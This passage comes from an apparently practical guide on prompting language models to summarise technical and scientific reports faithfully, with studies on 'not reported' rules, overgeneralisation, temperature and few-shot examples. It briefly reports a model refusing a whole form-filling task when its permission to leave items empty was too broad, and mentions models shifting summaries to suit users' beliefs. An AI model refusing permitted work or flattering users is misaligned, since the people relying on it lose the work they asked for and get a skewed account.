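The model might then answer that the report gives neither costs nor safety results. Even with permission to say that information is missing, a model can still invent it, as DeepSeek-V3 did with birthdays. If the permission is too broad, the model may refuse the whole task, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with Usman's form. The prompt should therefore limit the permission to the single item or conclusion and tell the model to continue with the rest, so that the reader still gets the other findings.

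Google Cloud suggests a related two-step method in which the model verifies that the information exists before answering. Its example prompt tells the model to write "No Info" and stop if the check fails. For a summary with several headings, the prompt should tell the model to go on to the next heading instead of stopping.

### A fixed list of fields

A plain request for a summary leaves the model to decide what matters. A list of named fields makes that decision in advance, so it mainly targets omissions. For the battery report, the list might be:

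> Report the number of cells, the result at each temperature, the proposed mechanism and the safety results.

Two of these items are in the report and two are not. Without a permitted empty answer, the list that prevents omissions can itself cause hallucinations, as in these invented outputs:

| Field | No empty answer allowed | With a not-reported rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 48 at 25 °C, 12 at 45 °C | 48 at 25 °C, 12 at 45 °C |
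| Result at 25 °C | Median life rose from 810 to 890 cycles | Median life rose from 810 to 890 cycles |
| Result at 45 °C | No effect | No effect |
| Proposed mechanism | Slower breakdown of the electrolyte | Not reported |
| Safety results | No problems observed | Not reported |

Usman's required fields had this effect on most models, so the form, as well as the instructions, has to allow for missing information. Many applications make the model choose from a fixed list of values, such as "passed" or "failed" for a safety test. The list needs to include "not reported", because otherwise the model can't follow an instruction to write it without breaking the format.

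A list of fields can also cause omissions, because the model may leave out an important result that no field covers. An extra field for unexpected results or limitations can catch some of these, as long as the model is allowed to leave that field empty too.

### Named fields in a newsletter on clinical trials

Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, a newsletter that summarises randomised trials for physicians in general internal medicine, compared a plain request with a prompt that listed fields and said to write "not reported" when information was missing. The newsletter uses abstracts because the full papers are usually behind a paywall.

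The test used 96 randomly selected abstracts. The baseline prompt was "Summarize this abstract", followed by the text. The engineered prompt listed the trial details to include and told the model to output nothing for any detail missing from the abstract. Zorcic and colleagues developed this prompt over several rounds and finalized its wording before the evaluation. One reviewer then compared the summaries with the abstracts and marked each detail as correct or incorrect.

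| Detail | Baseline prompt, correct | Engineered prompt, correct | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study phase (the stage of drug testing) | 54.5% | 97.1% | 42.6 |
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% | 40.6 |
| Blinding (who was kept unaware of the treatment given) | 59.7% | 92.2% | 32.5 |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% | 18.9 |
| Primary outcome (the main result the trial measured) | 84.4% | 92.7% | 8.3 |
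| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% | 6.2 |

Most of these large gains probably came from fewer omissions rather than fewer hallucinations. A detail counted as correct only if it was present and accurate, so a missing sample size scored the same as a wrong one, and the baseline prompt did not ask for the sample size. The gains were largest for details that a plain summary can easily skip and smallest for the patients and the main result, which almost any summary of a trial will mention.

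Four of the 96 summaries from the engineered prompt (4.2%) still contained information that was absent from the abstract. Zorcic and colleagues give no such figure for the baseline prompt, so we can't tell whether the engineered prompt made these additions more or less common. With only four cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

The scores for individual details also don't show whether the not-reported rule works. The scores for study phase, blinding and comparison groups don't correspond to whole numbers of summaries out of 96, so the reviewer probably scored these details only when the abstract reported them. If so, the scores exclude the cases the rule is meant for, where the abstract leaves the detail out.

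The experiment has other weaknesses. It changed the list and the rule together, so their effects can't be separated. The reviewer was one of the paper's authors, and no second person checked the scores. The paper is also inconsistent about the model. It lists GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as the model for all the summaries up to March 2025, but then lists three models that the newsletter used in turn, ending with GPT-4o mini. If different models wrote the baseline and engineered summaries, some of the gain may have come from the change of model. All three are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

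In a later check, another author compared 30 random summaries from September and October 2025 with their abstracts on seven details. This check came closer to measuring hallucinations because it no longer counted a missing detail as one. It also counted a correct statement that the abstract didn't report something as accurate. She found one error in sample size, one in the primary outcome, two in the comparator (the treatment or placebo against which a trial tests the new treatment), and none in the other four details.

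That is four errors in 210 checks, or 1.9%. Between 7% and 13% of the summaries had an error, depending on whether some had more than one. The check ignored statements outside the seven details, but it suggests that hallucinations in those details were uncommon by then. It doesn't show that the prompt was the reason, because it included no summaries from the baseline prompt.

The experiment is good evidence that prompts should name the details a summary must contain. The support for telling the model to write "not reported" when a detail is missing comes more from Usman's finding about required fields, which concerned posts and support tickets.

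### Cautionary prompts and planted false details

Experiments on medical advice provide clearer evidence that an added instruction can reduce hallucinations. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 simulated patient cases and planted one fabricated detail in each, such as a laboratory test or medical condition. Six models responded to the cases under default settings, with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and at temperature 0. A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

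The cautionary prompt reduced the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. Models were slightly more likely to hallucinate on shorter versions of the cases.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the planted-detail test with GPT-5. The model accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's. A single cautionary prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. A model's default error rate may therefore not predict very well how it responds to an instruction.

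These percentages don't carry over to summaries. The models were asked to support medical decisions, and Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the danger as a misleading phrase that leads to a confident wrong answer. A summary could repeat the false detail and still be faithful, because the detail was in the text the models received.

Suppose the battery report also gave a "Halden index" of 4, a measure that does not exist. A summary that included the value would be faithful, but it would contain a hallucination if it also explained what the index measures or called 4 a good result, since the report contains neither statement. The planted-detail experiments suggest that a cautionary instruction can make such additions less common.

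The same caution could also make a summary worse. A model told to distrust doubtful details may drop the index or replace it with a real measure, leaving the reader with a wrong picture of the report. If readers need a warning about suspicious content, the prompt can ask for it separately:

> Report each value as the document gives it. List any value that looks wrong under a separate heading, and do not correct it.

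### Guidance from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

All three companies publish advice on grounding, which means tying a model's answer to supplied sources. None of their prompting guides gives error rates with and without the recommended wording.

Anthropic gives the most direct advice on declining to answer. Its first basic strategy is to let the model say "I don't know", which it says can "drastically reduce false information", though it gives no figures. In its example, an analysis of a company report, the model may decline when it is unsure or when the report lacks the necessary information. Anthropic lists restricting the model to the source document later, among the advanced techniques.

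Anthropic's citation feature links statements to passages in the source. In Anthropic's announcement of the feature, Endex, a customer that builds AI tools for financial firms, said it had cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. This is a customer's account of a software feature, not a test of prompt wording, and the figure combines hallucinations with formatting problems.

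Google Cloud offers the strictest wording, but parts of its advice conflict. Its sample grounding prompt for Gemini 3 tells the model not to "assume or infer from the provided facts", although the same guide warns against broad bans on inference. The sample also tells the model to treat anything the text doesn't mention as "completely untruthful". That is a bad rule for a technical summary, because the model could write that the battery had no safety problems when the report just doesn't mention any. The sample also uses "unsupported", which is a better word.

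Google's general guide gives a shorter instruction, "Respond with only the text provided". In its example, the model answers a question about a router by copying the relevant lines from the manual. That wording could turn a summary into a string of quotations, so "use only information from the text" is clearer.

OpenAI's advice has changed with its models. For GPT-5.5, the company's guide recommends specifying which claims need support, how much evidence is enough and what the model should do when evidence is missing. For material such as summaries for sharing, it suggests replacing unsupported details with placeholders or clearly labelled assumptions. It also advises reserving words such as "never" and "only" for requirements that allow no exceptions. Limiting the summary to the document is arguably such a requirement when readers will treat every sentence as a report of the document's content.

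The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, has no section on grounding in supplied documents. Instead, it encourages the user to let the model make reasonable assumptions when a detail is unclear, state them and carry on. This makes sense for long tasks such as programming, where stopping to ask can waste hours. In a summary, even a labelled assumption adds something that the document doesn't contain. An application that uses OpenAI's general wording in its system prompt should therefore make an exception for summaries:

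> Do not fill gaps in the document with assumptions, even reasonable ones. Write "not reported" and continue.

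## Preserve the scope and certainty of the findings

A source restriction keeps outside facts out of a summary, but the model can still overgeneralise the source's findings. For example, "The additive extends battery life" uses only information from the battery report but is broader than the report's finding. The model broadens a finding by leaving out or rewording its limits, so the prompt needs to specify which limits to keep.

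### How a summary broadens a finding

Here is a faithful sentence about the battery report:

> At 25 °C, the additive raised the median life of the tested cells from 810 to 890 cycles.

The table applies each of the three forms of overgeneralisation to it separately.

| Change | Broader sentence | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping quantities and conditions | "The additive made batteries last longer." | The gain appeared at every temperature |
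| Turning a past result into a present-tense rule | "At 25 °C, the additive raises median cell life from 810 to 890 cycles." | Other cells will show the same gain |
| Turning description into advice | "Manufacturers should use the additive in cells that run at 25 °C." | Somebody has weighed the gain against cost and safety |

A model often makes several of these changes at once. Peters and Chin-Yee give the example of a trial in which a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The model omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added the word "safe".

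A summary can also make a finding sound more certain than it is. If the battery report added that the additive "may reduce swelling", a summary without "may" would present a possibility as a result. If a survey found fewer failures in vehicles whose batteries contain the additive, summarizing this as "The additive prevents failures" would present an association as a cause, when the owners who chose those batteries might also drive less.

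### Ten models and three prompts

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, starting with four older ones in January 2024 and adding six newer ones in March 2025. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from four multidisciplinary journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of full medical articles.

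The experiment compared three prompts on the abstracts. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) quotes the simple prompt's request to "provide a summary of the main findings". The step-by-step prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study of other tasks. The accuracy prompt included instructions to "stay faithful to the source material" and not to "introduce any inaccuracies". None of these phrases mentions tense, populations or recommendations.

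Two researchers coded every text as generalised or restricted. A text was generalised if its results included at least one unquantified claim about a whole category, one present-tense claim or one recommendation. They coded the original abstracts in the same way, because scientists write broad conclusions too. A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, also coded 100 of them. Agreement was good, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95.

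Six models received all three prompts. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts already had one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
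| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across all the abstracts, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). This would raise a rate of 50% to about 66%, with an interval from 53% to 77%. The result was only just significant (p = 0.020, against the study's threshold of 0.025, which allowed for multiple analyses). The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall.

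The effects varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. The accuracy prompt nearly doubled DeepSeek's count, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24, a change small enough to be chance in a sample of 100. The step-by-step prompt seems to have helped Llama 3.3 and hurt DeepSeek. The table therefore gives no basis for predicting whether a general request for accuracy would help or hurt a new model.

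Experts had already summarised the same 100 clinical studies for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so their summaries could be compared with the models' summaries of the full articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so a summary can be short without being broader than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee note that press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding, might do worse than the experts.

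### Why the accuracy prompt backfired

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that an instruction mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely through "ironic rebound", just as people who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They present this as an untested conjecture, and their own results give it little support. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 68 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 75 with the step-by-step phrase, which forbids nothing. The accuracy prompt combined a positive instruction (stay faithful) with a negative one (no inaccuracies), so the experiment can't show which mattered. Prohibitions also don't always backfire, since a cautionary prompt reduced errors in the experiments with planted false details.

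Length is a simpler explanation. A summary counts as generalised if it contains a single broad claim, so a longer summary has more chances to fail. Suppose each sentence about a result has a 20% chance of being too broad, independently of the others. A summary with three such sentences has a 49% chance of containing at least one broad claim, and one with six has a 74% chance. If the accuracy prompt made DeepSeek write more, its count of generalised summaries could have risen a great deal even if each sentence was no more likely to be too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee report no lengths for the three prompts, and their statistical analysis did not adjust for length, but they have published the summaries, so anyone could check.

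The results also depend on how tense is coded, at least for the older models. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results of four of these models by type of change, for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, as many summaries went from restricted to generalised as went from past to present tense. This is expected, because their definition of a claim about a whole category requires the present tense. For these models, the main measure therefore shows little more than whether a text states any result in the present tense.

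With the accuracy prompt, GPT-4 Turbo replaced a quantified claim with one about a whole category in 47 of 200 summaries, down from 51 without it. It changed past tense to present in 47 summaries, up from 41, and added a recommendation in 10, up from 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern, except that the number of summaries that dropped quantities stayed at 31.

With the accuracy prompt, 17 more of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 200 summaries had generalised conclusions. Ten of these were new overgeneralisations. The other seven reflect a fall in the opposite error, in which the model narrows a conclusion that the abstract states broadly. Keeping the abstract's broad wording is more faithful, but it raises the count of generalised conclusions. The same applies to four of the ten extra summaries for GPT-4 Turbo.

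DeepSeek's result is harder to dismiss. Its new overgeneralisations rose from 29 to 67 per 100 abstracts, while the opposite error fell only from three to zero. The paper's tables don't break down the newer models' errors by type, so the 38 extra cases could be mostly changes of tense or include many lost conditions. The difference matters a lot to anyone who relies on the summaries.

### Whether a change of tense is an error

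Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study measures how closely summaries follow the source's wording, which shows little about whether they misinform readers. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, authors routinely go further in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. On this view, the study counts every departure from an abstract's wording as an error and cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

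Some of the published examples support Grawitch. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer in adults with obesity. DeepSeek kept the population but changed the verb to "is associated with", which Peters and Chin-Yee list as an overgeneralisation. Another abstract described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". Few readers would act differently because of either change.

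Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be useful and well supported. They count them anyway because someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for a wider conclusion, and the original researchers may have avoided one because they lacked the evidence. Changing a result from the past tense to the present extends it from a particular sample to cases that nobody tested. The argument from discussion sections is also weaker than it looks, because the models received only the abstract in the main tests.

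A later experiment gives some support to their concern about claims without quantities. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked scientists and laypeople to rate claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged these claims more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. So a scientist may write such a sentence with exceptions in mind that a lay reader won't think of. But the ratings can't fully separate how broadly readers interpreted a claim from how much they believed it. *Generics in science communication* also notes that the claims appeared without surrounding text and came only from psychology and biomedicine.

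For a technical summary, a sensible compromise is to count omitted details separately from changes of tense. Omitting a population, quantity or condition is a serious error if it could change a decision. A change of tense alone is usually minor if the sentence still makes clear who or what the researchers tested.

### Specific instructions

Instead of asking for accuracy in general, a prompt can name the features that the summary must keep:

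> Report results in the past tense. For each result, keep the sample or population, the test conditions and the numbers. Keep words that limit certainty, such as "may" or "was associated with". Do not add recommendations that the report does not make.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend past-tense summaries, and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* repeats the advice, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not test it. A past-tense instruction would almost certainly lower their count even if the summaries still lost other limits, because their measure follows tense so closely. For example, "The additive extended battery life" is in the past tense but omits the temperature. Jaaouine and King also compared simple and more complex instructions in a pilot, but their results are of limited use here because overlap metrics would hardly register a change of tense.

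The best evidence for specific instructions comes from longer texts. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied research reports that draw conclusions from many documents. Two models wrote reports on 61 questions about AI research under four conditions. Some versions of the prompt included instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. GPT-5 then compared each main conclusion with the cited documents and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion lacked an important qualification or had a worse problem.

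| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna, conclusions scoring 3 or more | Claude Sonnet 5, conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to summarising a supplied document, and in both the instructions halved the rate for both models. The instructions reduced the rate less when the models used web search, probably because the models rarely opened the pages they cited (Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%).

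The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparison. In a check on 73 claims, a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had scored that high. GPT-5 may also score claims more favorably just because they are phrased cautiously, which would make the reports written with instructions look better than they are. Still, the result shows that the right instructions can reduce overclaiming in models from 2026. It is unknown whether they work equally well for a summary of one paper.

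Singha Roy and colleagues found that the problem was worse when a question asked which of two methods looked more promising, because the model tended to drop qualifications to justify a choice. Models can also shift their summaries to suit the user's beliefs, according to *Narrative License*, a project page from a University of Pennsylvania research group. "Summarise the results for the additive" is therefore a safer request than "Summarise the evidence that the additive works."

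Prompts may need a separate instruction about causal claims. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of cross-sectional research, which measures everything at one point in time and so rarely establishes a cause. Five models each summarised 100 cross-sectional articles, and the summaries sometimes removed hedges or introduced causal claims where the articles described only associations.

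Silicon Canals, a news site, gives figures from the same research for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The model made causal claims in 99.3% of its summaries of the original abstracts. Many of those claims may have been faithful, since the abstracts themselves used causal language. But the rate was still 89.8% after the researchers reworded the abstracts. A note about the study's method cut it to 41.7%. For a survey, a prompt could include a similar note:

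> This is a survey taken at one point in time. Report associations as associations, not as causes.

The evidence for the individual instructions is uneven:

| Instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Use the past tense for results | Peters and Chin-Yee recommend it but did not test it |
| Keep the population and the numbers | Named fields brought large gains in the newsletter experiment by Zorcic and colleagues, on older models and mostly through fewer omissions |
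| Match certainty to the evidence | Singha Roy and colleagues halved overclaiming in long reports based on full documents |
| Keep associations as associations | A note on method more than halved causal claims by GPT-4.1 |
| Add no recommendations | None of these experiments tested it separately |

The summary should use the past tense only for results. In a manual, "the valve closes at 5 bar" is a specification, and changing "closes" to "closed" would turn it into a single event. The prompt forbids only adding recommendations that aren't in the source, because many engineering reports contain recommendations that the summary has to keep.

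There is little direct evidence on newer models. Grawitch tried the three original prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and did not reliably find the same overgeneralisations. Grawitch acknowledges that this is an anecdote about one article. It justifies retesting the accuracy prompt on current models, but not assuming that the problem is gone, especially since both models in the 2026 experiment on research reports still often overclaimed without specific instructions.

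### Requested length and lay audiences

Stating the conditions of a finding takes more words. The faithful sentence about the battery report is more than three times as long as "The additive extends battery life." A strict word limit could therefore encourage overgeneralisation, but the experiment with length limits described earlier had mixed results and did not measure overgeneralisation separately.

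The research reports don't suggest that shorter is safer or that longer is. For the same system, longer reports had slightly more overclaiming, but the correlation was weak (0.12). The reports written from full documents with instructions were 30% to 40% longer than the originals and had much less of it. Singha Roy and colleagues describe the improved claims as adding limitations and dropping conclusive language, which would account for some of the extra length. Someone who needs a short summary can tell the model what to sacrifice first:

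> If space is short, leave out a less important result instead of removing the conditions from a result you keep.

This leaves something out to avoid overgeneralising. That is reasonable when the reader can consult the full document, though none of these experiments tested this approach. If one result limits another, the two should stay together. In the battery report, for example, the lack of effect at 45 °C should be the last thing cut.

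The effect of asking for a lay summary is even less clear. Peters and Chin-Yee did not tell the models to write for a particular audience or adopt a role, but suggest that such prompts might change the rate. The comparison by Stenzl and colleagues doesn't show the effect either, because people wrote its lay summaries. The study of how people interpret broad claims suggests that errors of scope matter more for lay readers, who are more likely to take a broad sentence at face value.

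A summary can use plain language without broadening the claim. For example, "At 25 °C, cells with the additive lasted about 10% longer, but at 45 °C it made no difference" contains no technical terms beyond the temperatures. A prompt for a lay summary can therefore ask for simple words and repeat that the summary must keep the conditions.

### Temperature

Some applications let the user set the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens according to the probabilities it has computed. Other temperatures change those probabilities before the choice:

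> New probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

Here p is the original probability and T is the temperature. When T is below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. The formula does not work when T is 0, where the model takes the most probable token every time.

Suppose that after "At 25 °C, the additive", the model gives "raised" a probability of 60% and "raises" 40%. At a temperature of 0.7, the probabilities become about 64% and 36%, so the incorrect "raises" still appears in more than a third of summaries. At a temperature of 0, it never appears. But if the original probabilities were reversed, a temperature of 0 would produce "raises" every time. Lowering the temperature therefore helps only when the correct wording is already more likely than the error, and otherwise makes the error more frequent.

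Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. That would lower a rate of 50% to about 19%. Their standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 50% to 88% for the reduction in odds. Only 400 of the summaries used a temperature of 0, and all came from models accessed through an API. These models did not include ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the finding doesn't cover the model that the accuracy prompt affected most.

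The planted-detail experiment found no significant benefit from a temperature of 0, but the two results can both be true. "Raised" and "raises" may be almost equally probable, in which case less randomness can make the model more likely to use the source's wording. When a model elaborates on a fabricated laboratory test, the elaboration may be its most probable answer, which a temperature of 0 would preserve. The high average error rate under default settings fits this explanation, but neither study reports the token probabilities that would confirm it. The experiments also used different models and tasks, and a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect.

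A low temperature is worth trying for summaries because it may reduce overgeneralisation and takes no extra work, but many chat applications don't offer the setting. Zorcic and colleagues used 0.4 for all their newsletter summaries, so their results don't show whether a lower temperature would have helped.

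## Choose and write examples for the prompt

Instructions to keep the conditions of a finding or to write "not reported" describe a good summary in general terms. A prompt can also include demonstrations, which are example documents with their summaries for the model to imitate. Few-shot prompting uses a few demonstrations, and zero-shot prompting uses none. Demonstrations give good control over the form of a summary, but the evidence that they reduce hallucinations is weak, and a demonstration that contains errors may add hallucinations.

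### How demonstrations work

A demonstration is text in the context window, so it affects the model's output only within that prompt and does not retrain the model. If the prompt contains a report followed by a three-sentence summary in the past tense, the model is more likely to summarize the next report in three past-tense sentences. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied tasks where the model picks a label for each input. They found that the features of the examples that mattered most were the set of possible labels, the kind of text in the inputs and the overall format. For summaries, the equivalent features are probably the format, length, level of detail and what to write when something is missing.

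A model can also pick up unintended patterns from its examples. If every example ends with "Safety: not reported", the model may write the same for a report that does have safety results. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends varied examples for this reason.

### Two demonstrations about batteries

The battery report can serve as the first demonstration in a prompt for summarising other test reports:

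> Example report: We tested 48 battery cells at 25 °C. The additive raised median life from 810 to 890 charge cycles. In 12 cells at 45 °C, it had no effect.
>
> Example summary: In 48 cells at 25 °C, the additive raised median life from 810 to 890 charge cycles. In 12 cells at 45 °C, it had no effect. Safety: not reported.

The summary keeps the null result at 45 °C and gives it as much space as the positive one. It also attaches the sample and temperature to each result, and marks the missing item instead of skipping it. A second invented example shows that the safety line depends on the document:

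> Example report: We tested 30 cells at 25 °C. A thicker separator cut median life from 700 to 640 charge cycles. No cell caught fire in a puncture test.
>
> Example summary: In tests of 30 cells at 25 °C, a thicker separator cut median life from 700 to 640 charge cycles. No cell caught fire in a puncture test.

Real examples should resemble the documents that the prompt will handle, and these two are so short that their summaries hardly compress anything. Anthropic suggests enclosing each example in tags so that the model can tell it apart from the instructions. A sentence after the examples can also limit their role:

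> The examples show the form of the summary. Take facts only from the new report.

### The clinical study by Van Veen and colleagues

In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on four tasks: condensing the findings of a radiology report, shortening a patient's question, listing a patient's problems from progress notes, and turning a doctor-patient conversation into an assessment and plan.

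For each new input, the researchers retrieved the most similar documents from the rest of the data and put them in the prompt with their expert summaries. They started with no examples in the prompt, then tried one, two, four and so on until the prompts no longer fitted. They also fine-tuned the open models, which means training them further on examples.

A single example in the prompt considerably improved the score for shared medical concepts in almost all cases. On one set of chest X-ray reports, fine-tuning typically worked better than one example for the better open models, but most models beat the best fine-tuned model when given enough examples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without fine-tuning, did far better than the open models once they had enough examples.

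These scores measured how closely a summary matched an expert's. Examples written by the same kind of expert raise the scores because they show the model which words and details the experts prefer. The prompt also included an instruction to use the examples "to guide word choice".

Ten physicians then compared GPT-4's summaries with the experts' on three of the tasks, without knowing who had written which. GPT-4 had as many examples as would fit. The physicians rated its summaries as equal in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Asked which summary contained less false information, they favoured GPT-4 overall and on two of the three tasks. A separate analysis divided fabricated information into three types:

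| Type of fabricated information | GPT-4 with examples | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting something ambiguous | 6% of samples | 9% of samples |
| Changing a fact so that it became wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Inventing information | 5% | 12% |

The physicians never saw summaries that GPT-4 had written without examples, so the study can't show that the examples made it more accurate. The study did use automatic scores to compare summaries written with and without examples, but the correlation between those scores and the physicians' preferences was only about 0.2. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a later scoping review, also questions the claim that the models outperformed experts, because of the study's design and evaluation method.

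The inputs were also much shorter than most technical reports. The radiology findings averaged 52 to 160 tokens, depending on the dataset, and the progress notes averaged about 1,000.

### Tests with and without examples

Almost no studies have directly tested whether examples in the prompt reduce hallucinations in summaries of scientific and engineering documents. Jaaouine and King compared seven prompts on research abstracts, but none contained an example. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) used research papers and government reports, but it compared sets of examples with each other and scored the summaries only by overlap with a reference summary. The closest tests all come from medicine.

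In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) directly counted hallucinations in summaries that GPT-4 wrote for patients from doctors' notes. The prompt contained either no examples or five. In one condition, the five examples were doctors' original summaries. In another, the researchers had removed or replaced everything in the summaries that the notes did not support. Two final-year medical students then checked 20 summaries per condition without knowing which prompt had produced them.

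| Examples in the prompt | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five as doctors wrote them | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| Five corrected | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| None | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Summaries prompted with corrected examples contained eight hallucinations, against nine with no examples, which is not a clear improvement. Uncorrected examples did worst, with 14, but the gap between uncorrected and corrected examples could also be chance. If the conditions are treated as separate samples, the published standard deviations give a 95% interval for the effect of correction from about 0.8 fewer hallucinations per summary to 0.2 more. The paper's abstract presents the drop from 0.70 to 0.40 hallucinations per summary as a real effect, but its results section more accurately calls the difference "only marginal".

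Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, tested more models on Chinese scan reports. They gave each model zero, one or three randomly chosen examples. Three clinicians rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing the model or the prompt. The table averages their ratings over the five commercial models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For PET-CT, a whole-body scan with long reports, it covers only four because the prompts with examples were too long for ERNIE Bot.

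| Report and rating | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, correctness | 3.96 | 4.13 | 4.15 |
| CT, conciseness | 2.15 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| Ultrasound, correctness | 3.71 | 3.84 | 4.03 |
| Ultrasound, conciseness | 2.10 | 3.63 | 3.75 |
| PET-CT, correctness | 3.48 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| PET-CT, conciseness | 2.85 | 2.75 | 3.05 |

Examples made the CT and ultrasound summaries much more concise and slightly more correct. Some of the gain in correctness may reflect the shorter text. On the PET-CT reports, correctness hardly changed on average, and for one model, Tongyi Qianwen, it fell from 3.73 to 3.55 with three examples. The clinicians judged correctness against the radiologist's own summary, so the ratings measure faithfulness only indirectly.

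In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write one-sentence summaries of emergency patients. Without examples, the model attributed past events to the current visit, so the researchers added three examples from similar cases to the prompt. Physicians later rated the model's summaries as more accurate than those written by other physicians, but the researchers did not count the errors under either prompt. An instruction to separate past events from the current visit might have worked as well.

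A plain instruction seems to be enough for some tasks. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* reports that prompts without examples produced accurate summaries of clinical notes. But when the researchers extracted specific items, the model made mistakes about what counted as a compressive wrap or a pneumatic pump, and they had to reword the prompt or add examples. Examples are also useful in an engineering prompt for clarifying terms, such as which events count as a "failure".

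Examples probably mattered more for older models. *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (2023), whose tasks included summarising code, called the results without examples "catastrophic". Models from late 2026 follow written instructions far better, and none of these tests included such a model. It makes sense to start with instructions alone and add an example only for what the instructions fail to convey.

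### How many examples, and which ones

Anthropic recommends three to five examples. Fewer may be enough to control form, since the first example produced most of the gain in conciseness on CT and ultrasound reports in ratings by Hu and colleagues. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, overlap scores for summaries rose as the researchers added examples, then fell as the context filled up. The best number of examples will differ between models and documents.

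The same paper tested several ways of choosing examples: those most similar to the new document, a varied set, only difficult ones, or a set arranged from easy to difficult. None was significantly better than a random choice in any of the nine combinations of three models and three collections of documents. With only three runs per setting, the tests could have missed small differences. Similar examples did help when there were only a few, but that result is for all the paper's tasks combined, not for summaries alone.

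*Decoding large language models for radiology* recommends examples that cover different aspects of the task in one consistent format. For technical summaries, the examples could include a document with a null result, one with a missing item, and one whose main finding holds only under certain conditions. Every example should use the same headings and the same wording for missing items.

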